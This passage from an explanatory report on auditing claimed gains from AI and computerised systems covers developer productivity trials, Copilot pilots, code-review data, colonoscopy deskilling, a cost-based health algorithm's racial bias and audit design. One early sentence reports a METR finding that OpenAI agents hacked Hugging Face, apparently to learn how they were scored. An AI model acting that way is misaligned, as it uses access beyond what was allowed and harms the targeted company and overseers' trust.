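Amazon has since moved somewhat towards measuring results. The Decoder reports that the company replaced raw token use with "normalized deployments", a count of useful AI-generated code. This count still depends on someone's judgment of what is useful. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that new guidance in October 2026 urged Amazon's engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business. Amazon has not abandoned AI metrics, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

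### From single cases to rates

A good investigation can establish how a false figure arose and who knew about it. With enough access, it may also suggest a motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed six days at OpenAI's offices, concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to have acted mainly to understand how they were scored.

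Such cases cannot show how common the problem is. On average,

exposed cases = false claims × chance that a false claim comes to light.

Five exposed cases could mean that there were ten false claims and half were exposed, or that there were 500 and only 1% were exposed. An auditor who knows only about the five cases cannot tell which is true.

The exposed cases are also unlikely to be typical. The SEC looks for statements that mislead investors, so its cases come from companies that sell shares. It would not normally pursue a hospital that overstated a system's savings to its own board. Journalists depend on people willing to talk, so they may never learn of a practice known to only two or three managers. Large gaps between claim and reality make better news and stronger legal cases than small ones, so the typical overstatement is probably less extreme than nate's alleged one.

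Financial failure may also affect which cases become known. Investors in nate lost nearly all their money, and Presto's shares had left Nasdaq before the SEC issued its order. If another start-up had used people in the same way while building software that eventually worked, its investors would have had less reason to complain, and outsiders might never have learned that its early automation rate was false.

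## Surveys and controlled trials of claimed productivity gains

An organisation can overstate its gains in good faith, because figures for "hours saved" usually come from asking staff, who may misjudge the time. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. BABL AI's *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* gives an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on the users' own reports. A controlled trial instead compares work done with the system to similar work done without it.

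### Why people misjudge the time they save

Someone who reports that a tool saved half an hour has measured, at most, how long the task took with the tool. They can only guess how long it would have taken without it.

People can also easily mistake less effort for less time, because time spent waiting may be less tiring than time spent typing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR in which one developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort". Another noticed no difference, and the researchers could not tell how much this mattered. Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it giving instructions, waiting and checking the AI's output.

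Self-reported time savings can miss work that comes later. Someone who finishes a draft in 5 minutes instead of 20 will report saving 15 minutes, without knowing that a colleague will have to correct it the next day. Similarly, METR found that the AI-written code it studied still needed work after passing its tests.

Staff also usually know which answer their employer hopes for, particularly when it has just paid for the tool. Those who want to keep their licence for the tool have a reason to overstate the gains, while those who fear for their jobs may understate them.

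### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI.

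The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
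| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, but they still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they misjudged how AI affected the time.

The result is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes. The raw difference between the two sets of tasks was 34%. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

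Developers defined their tasks before random assignment decided whether they could use AI, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting one task into three. They could still do more within a task. When they could use AI, developers wrote 47% more code per hour that they had forecast the task would take, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. Developers who said that AI had expanded their work slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what would be expected if bigger tasks explained the slowdown.

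The trial's main measure still relied on hours that developers logged themselves. But they reported only how long a task took, not how long it would have taken otherwise. Optimism about AI would presumably have shortened the times they logged for AI tasks, so it is unlikely to explain a slowdown.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Developers who overestimated the AI may also have kept using it when it was slowing them down. Much ordinary programming lacks several of these conditions. Earlier randomised trials by other researchers, on small artificial tasks, found speedups of 21% and 56%.

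### The follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

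METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

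A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, for an average saving of 31%. If the developer withholds those three, a perfectly run trial of the other seven will show a saving of 10%.

Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade people to work without AI.

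METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change. It bases this belief partly on conversations with developers, who had misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to tools from early 2025, and an auditor should not use it as an estimate for current ones. In the follow-up, METR's own figures for the original group went from 19% more time to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, says that group's result was essentially unchanged. The earlier finding that developers can misjudge even the direction of the effect still stands. The follow-up cannot show whether their judgment has improved, because it lacks a reliable measurement to compare with their beliefs.

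### Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade

A survey can correct for some of these errors. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a three-month pilot with 1,000 licences, mostly about office tasks. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department asked them to keep a one-week diary of every task for which they used Copilot, recording how long it took and how long they estimated it would have taken without Copilot.

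The department counted the time people spent on a task as a loss if they did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, 20 minutes spent generating a picture that someone would not otherwise have made reduced the estimated total saving by 20 minutes.

After these adjustments, the diaries showed small time savings for most kinds of task. Copilot saved the most time on writing, but scheduling and generating images took longer with it. The department found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. It also consulted six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement.

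Despite these results, 72% of diary respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved, though, because staff may reasonably like a tool that just makes their work more pleasant.

Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those who did were volunteers. The department compared respondents with other staff on characteristics such as age and grade and decided the results needed no adjustment, but acknowledged that there could be biases it had not identified. If licence holders who returned no diary saved no time, the average saving across all licences would be about a third of the diary figure.

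To check the diaries, researchers also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short set tasks, such as summarising information, analysing data and making slides. They timed each task, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Participants therefore didn't have to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot. But the department had not assigned people to the two groups at random, and with only 11 people spread over several kinds of task, one unusually quick person could change the result. Researchers could use the sessions to spot a badly wrong diary estimate, but not to calculate a reliable average time saving.

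Auditors can also use activity records to test whether a claimed saving is plausible. Microsoft's dashboard showed an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to produce the 26 minutes a day reported in the larger civil service trial. Staff in that trial may have used Copilot more often, so this comparison does not disprove its figure.

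The department did not find higher productivity, but this does not show that productivity stayed the same, because the department did not compare the output of staff with and without Copilot. It assigned 30% of the licences at random, so it could have compared the staff who received those licences with similar colleagues who were not selected in the draw.

### From more code to reviewed code

Saved time benefits an organisation only if people use it for something worthwhile. An auditor therefore has to check whether speeding up an activity also improves the result the organisation wants.

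*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 802 developers at a software company with ample AI budgets. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the software. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

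AI may not have caused all of that rise, because the tools weren't assigned at random and developers chose when to start using them and how heavily. He and colleagues used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 30/24, or 1.25, instead of 30/20, or 1.5.

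The main estimate by He and colleagues was that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. This estimate depends on the assumption that, without AI, new users would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18% after adoption, and neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

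The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one extra day a month. These checks make simple gaming unlikely but, as He and colleagues stress, do not show what the extra code was worth. Lines of code are also easy to inflate, like the token counts at Amazon and Meta.

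The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

Two simple measures of quality changed much less. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed flat. The merge rate is hard to interpret because the reviewers had changed. The reversal rate is more informative because reversals happen after a change has been merged, but it doesn't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

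*Vibe Coding* describes less reassuring data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring software teams. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual developers' gains. These records show a trend in many companies but do not isolate the effect of AI.

### From code to releases and users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This study was not randomised either. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when developers were less likely to be using another AI tool privately.

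The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

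A company that reported commits would claim a gain of 180%, while one that reported releases would claim 30%. Both figures could be correct.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with effort at the current one. Suppose AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage. That stage's output then grows by a factor of

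[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming material, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half (an invented value), doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%, because somebody still has to review the code.

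Human review is a plausible bottleneck, as it was at the company that He and colleagues studied. But releases vary in how much work they contain. A team that publishes a new version every month will make 12 releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements as before. Some of the apparent loss between commits and releases may therefore come from how teams group changes into releases.

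Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used the new software. The number of new apps had risen in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. Either explanation fits the data, which exclude software that companies build for their own use.

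### Which comparisons were random

Random assignment matters because it makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. The studies differ in how far they achieved this.

| Study | How AI use was decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Coin toss for each task | Few developers, in an unusual setting |
| METR's follow-up | Random for each task submitted | Developers withheld tasks or refused to take part |
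| Department for Business and Trade | Mostly volunteers, some random licences | No comparison of output with and without Copilot |
| He and colleagues | Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI | Other changes may have coincided with adoption |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers chose which tools to adopt | Matched developers may differ in ways the data do not show |

An observational study is not always worse than a trial. METR's follow-up trial missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, while company records include them. He et al. could also follow people for 28 months, which few trials could do. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but that might deter even more people from taking part and would make real effects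 harder to detect.

### Holdout groups and guardrail metrics

An organisation that has already introduced a system can still run a trial by keeping a *holdout group*, which is chosen at random and goes without the system while everyone else uses it. At the invented support centre, 1,000 of 10,000 customers could stay on the old software. If many customers write in more than once, the centre should assign customers rather than individual queries, so that no customer moves between the two versions.

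Suppose each customer has one query, and independent checks find that the old software solved 50% of the problems in the holdout group, while the new software solved 56% in the other group. The gain is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9. With only 100 customers in the holdout group, the interval would be about −4 to 16, and the centre could not tell whether the upgrade had helped. The comparison must use independently checked solutions, because a random trial of the reported resolution rate would only give a more precise estimate of the upgrade's effect on a faulty figure.

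A *guardrail metric* is a second figure that must not get worse while an organisation tries to improve the first. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of code review alongside the number of pull requests. A rule that humans must review at least 85% of pull requests would have flagged the change at their company, but the number of merged pull requests did not.

The organisation should choose the limit before it sees the results and not treat a lack of statistical significance as proof of safety. Suppose the support centre will accept a rise of up to 2 points in repeat contacts. If its trial finds a rise of 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1 to 3, the result is not statistically significant, but the true rise could still exceed the limit.

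People can also game a guardrail. If a company requires human review, reviewers could meet the rule by approving everything without reading it. He and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the depth of review as well as its coverage, though a target for written comments might produce more pointless comments.

### What a trial can miss

A short trial may measure only how people perform while they are still learning. In He and colleagues' data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the estimated gain reached a factor of two only after nine months. Harm can also take time to appear, for instance if developers gradually stop understanding their own code. A year-long holdout group would capture more of these delayed effects, but the software may change several times by then, so the result may describe versions that nobody uses any more.

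The groups in a trial can also affect each other. Suppose every developer at a company completes 10 changes a month, and half of them then receive an AI tool. Their output rises to 12, but the others have to review the extra code and fall to 9. The trial shows a difference of 3 changes a month, although the company's average has risen by only half a change per developer. A trial can also understate the gain if people without the tool use what their colleagues made with it. Assigning whole teams to each group reduces both problems when most contact is within teams, but leaves fewer units to compare.

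Random assignment cannot reveal effects on outcomes that nobody recorded. Some developers in METR's follow-up said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. A comparison of completion times would miss these differences. Benefits to particular groups can also go unnoticed. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. It could detect this difference, and have something to follow up, only because its diary asked about health conditions. The department tested many groups, so the result could be due to chance.

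## Searching for effects that nobody measured

A trial can miss a harm that nobody thought to record, and the theorem about omitted attributes does not show which attributes were omitted in a particular case. Auditors therefore have to look for such effects.

### A search in five steps

An AI system for colonoscopy is one example. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the video around anything that resembles a polyp, the general name for any growth in the bowel lining. The headline metric is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

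1. List everyone the system touches, including people who never use it. Besides patients and endoscopists, this system affects the pathologists who examine removed tissue, the trainees who learn with boxes on the screen, and patients whose doctor works without the AI that day. Field observation can add to the list, as it did with the pharmacist who had to split one steroid order into 14.
2. Trace where work, delay, risk and cost move. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, gives a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, a kind that rarely becomes cancer. Some patients therefore have a needless removal, and pathologists have more tissue to examine. The examination also takes nine seconds longer, which hardly matters.
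3. Ask what the metric stands for, and link data on that. The detection rate stands for fewer cancers and fewer deaths, but the same review notes that long-term studies of deaths are still lacking. An auditor could match each patient's colonoscopy record with a cancer registry.
4. Lengthen the time window. A missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, and doctors' habits may change over months. The longer window should include times when the system is switched off.
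5. Check outcomes that the system should not affect, known as *negative controls*.

Suppose the detection rate rises from 25% to 30% after a hospital installs the AI. The same doctors also examine stomachs without AI. If they start finding ulcers more often too, something else has probably changed, such as which patients the hospital receives. If the ulcer rate stays flat, the AI becomes a more likely explanation for the rise.

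A good negative control responds to the same outside influences as the main outcome but not to the system. Ulcer rates are imperfect on both counts, because they would not reflect a change in how patients clean their bowels before a colonoscopy, and they could rise because of the AI if it made doctors more careful in general. Using several controls with different weaknesses is safer.

### Detection without the AI

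Doctors who get used to the AI's boxes might search less carefully when there are none. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of this by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. They compared only the examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds. A hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted examinations would not have detected the drop.

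The AI may not have caused the drop. Nobody assigned the two periods at random, so a seasonal pattern or an existing downward trend could have produced it. Doctors may also have tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas. The remaining patients would then have had fewer to find, and the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The adjustment may not have captured this. Data from similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped, because a seasonal drop should have appeared there too.

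A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists detected a polyp of at least 5 mm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
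|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

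Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted detection rate fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in that phase.

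The Polish result is a good reason to keep monitoring unassisted detection, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Auditors can also start a search by asking what the measure stands for. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

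The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

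The algorithm was fair at predicting costs, which was its target. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm would have passed an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs.

But the programme was for people who needed care, so Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The scores didn't reflect this because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these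 patients had insurance, but people can still go without care because of transport, work, distrust or the way doctors treat them.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, not what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

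In a separate experiment that comes closer to a forecast, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the *label*, the quantity that the algorithm learns to predict. They tested each algorithm on patients outside its training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
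|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms performed similarly by the usual standards, but the Black share of the selected group was nearly twice as high with the last algorithm as with the first. Doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

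The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patient records. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results come from stored data. When the researchers published, they were still working with the company on a version for general use.

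*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) turned the case into a question for auditors: is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for what patients need? *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routine checking. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test. Some medical societies have moved to take race out of clinical formulas, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, but that would not have helped here because the algorithm never used race.

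### Two children's hospitals, one ordering system

With *computerised order entry*, doctors enter prescriptions and tests on a computer instead of on paper. It is usually judged by medication errors. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 analysis that pooled studies of adults, found about half as many errors as with paper. Two American children's hospitals that introduced the same commercial system also looked at deaths, which rose at one and fell at the other.

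*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) studied children transferred to a hospital in Pittsburgh. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) studied an intensive care unit in Seattle.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 children in intensive care, 284 of them transferred |
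| Period | 13 months before, 5 after | 13 months before, 13 after |
| Deaths before | 2.80% | 4.22% (transferred: 9.6%) |
| Deaths after | 6.57% | 3.46% (transferred: 6.29%) |

In Pittsburgh, the odds of death, adjusted for other risks, were 3.28 times as high after the change (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The declines in Seattle were not statistically significant.

Differences in how the hospitals introduced the system could explain much of the clash. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days. Joseph Carcillo, a co-author of the Pittsburgh study, says in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order that took seconds on paper could take 10 to 20 clicks, and that nurses could no longer prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) point out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy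 Changes* that staff also couldn't send orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Such delays are most dangerous for children who need treatment at once, and the group Han and colleagues studied included many such children.

Seattle's leaders discussed these problems with Pittsburgh before they introduced the system. According to a summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues, the leaders prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and stressed face-to-face talk between doctors and nurses. Computerised ordering does not always delay treatment. Syed, Wang and colleagues (2013) report in *Computer order entry systems in the emergency department* that urgent patients at three Canadian hospitals got their medication sooner after the hospitals introduced it.

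The studies also differ in design. Pittsburgh's five-month window could not cover every season, and staff were still learning the system during it. But the short window alone doesn't explain the different results, since Seattle's death rate did not rise in its first five months either.

Small numbers do not explain why Seattle's result for transferred children disagrees with Pittsburgh's, although Seattle had far fewer of these children. The published percentages fit 12 deaths among 125 transferred children before the change and 10 among 159 after, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.63, with a confidence interval of about 0.26 to 1.5. So few deaths cannot exclude a modest rise, but a tripling like Pittsburgh's is very unlikely.

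The cause of the deaths in Pittsburgh is still unclear. The hospital moved its dispensing of medicines to a central pharmacy and changed staff roles when it introduced the system, and neither study had a comparison group without the system. For *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) brought together seven experts, who called the two studies "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". An auditor can reasonably conclude that how a hospital introduces such a system matters a great deal, and that results from one hospital are a poor guide to results at another.

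Reported gains need the same caution. At a third children's hospital, in California, mortality was 20% lower in the 18 months after computerised ordering began. But Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, told Stanford Medicine (2010) that the hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and set up rapid response teams, among other improvements.

### Chance findings

An auditor who checks many outcomes will sooner or later find a "significant" change by luck. At the usual 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real effect. If 20 such tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

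1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

On average, there will be one.

*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) compared five outcomes over four time windows in a Saudi intensive care unit for adults, which makes 20 tests. Only one had a p-value below 0.05. In the first month, patients spent an estimated 2.7 fewer days on a ventilator (p = 0.04). The time windows overlapped, so the tests were not independent and the 64% chance of at least one false positive does not strictly apply. A vendor could still have advertised that one result as a benefit, but Al-Dorzi and colleagues concluded that outcomes had not improved.

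One correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to just under 5%. The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, and missing a harm may be worse than investigating a false alarm.

*Advance registration* avoids some of this loss. Before looking at the data, the auditor records a short list of main outcomes, the time window and the size of change that would matter. The auditor then tests those outcomes strictly and treats any other finding only as a lead. Registration also prevents an auditor from trying several windows and reporting only the one with the most striking result.

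Leads need *replication*, a test of the same outcome on new data. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction, so out of 20 outcomes with no real effect, the auditor should expect an average of 0.025 to pass both rounds. The manufacturer's repeat of Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis was a replication. Replication doesn't protect against a flaw that both rounds share. If the Polish centres repeated their comparison in the same months of another year, a seasonal drop would recur.

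Chance is unlikely to explain the deaths in Pittsburgh. The confidence interval implies that chance alone would produce a result this extreme only about once in 100,000 times, so the result would remain significant after correcting for any plausible number of tests. That correction doesn't rule out the hospital's other changes as a cause, though.

Luck matters more when somebody counts significant results across many studies. *Effect of electronic records on mortality*, a 2024 review, covers 54 studies. Deaths fell significantly in 23, rose significantly in two and did not change significantly in 29. If the records had no effect anywhere, chance would produce one or two significant rises and about as many falls, so the two rises alone are weak evidence of harm. The 23 falls are far too many to be chance, but hospitals may be keener to publish good results, and other improvements in care may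 have coincided with the new records.

### Why a search cannot prove that there are no side effects

A search covers only the outcomes that someone has thought to list. Before Obermeyer and colleagues linked cost data to health data, an auditor could have checked the algorithm's cost predictions for years without seeing a problem. Other effects may fall on people who aren't in any records, or occur after the audit has ended.

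A study can miss a real change even in an outcome on the list. Al-Dorzi and colleagues found no difference in deaths, but they calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it was at least 5.2 percentage points. They could easily have missed a rise of 3 points, which would have meant 27 more deaths among the 898 patients treated after the change.

Finding no harm in a sample does not prove that there is none. If an auditor sees no harm in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or roughly 5%. In the invented support centre, if an auditor reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds no customer whom the software seriously misled, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 of the 10,000 customers each month. Reading 10,000 transcripts would lower that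 limit to about three a month, but not to zero.

An auditor can still report which outcomes they checked, how long they followed them and how large an effect they would probably have missed. They can write "We found no rise in deaths, and would probably have noticed one of 5 points or more" instead of "the system has no side effects", so that others can check the claim and improve on it.

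## Designing a review that does not rely on the headline metric

The organisation under review often chooses and pays the auditor, then decides whether to rehire them the next year, which gives the auditor reasons not to look too closely. Two field experiments, one on factory pollution in India and one on village roads in Indonesia, tested ways to make audits work better. In both, the researchers also measured the pollution or missing money themselves, so they could tell whether the audits had worked.

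### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has had yearly environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

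In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial of different rules, which they ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities to the new rules. They also assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced *back-checks*, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and the most accurate half earned 50% more than the least accurate quarter.

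Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect the checks. The table's figures for the new rules follow from the published estimates.

| Pollution readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

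The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of airborne particle readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit much as the ambulance calls clustered at eight minutes, but here a second measurement could rule out the innocent explanation that plants were aiming for the limit and just meeting it.

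Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported fewer compliant readings at the plants under the new rules. So even if the new system attracted auditors who were more honest, that does not explain the result.

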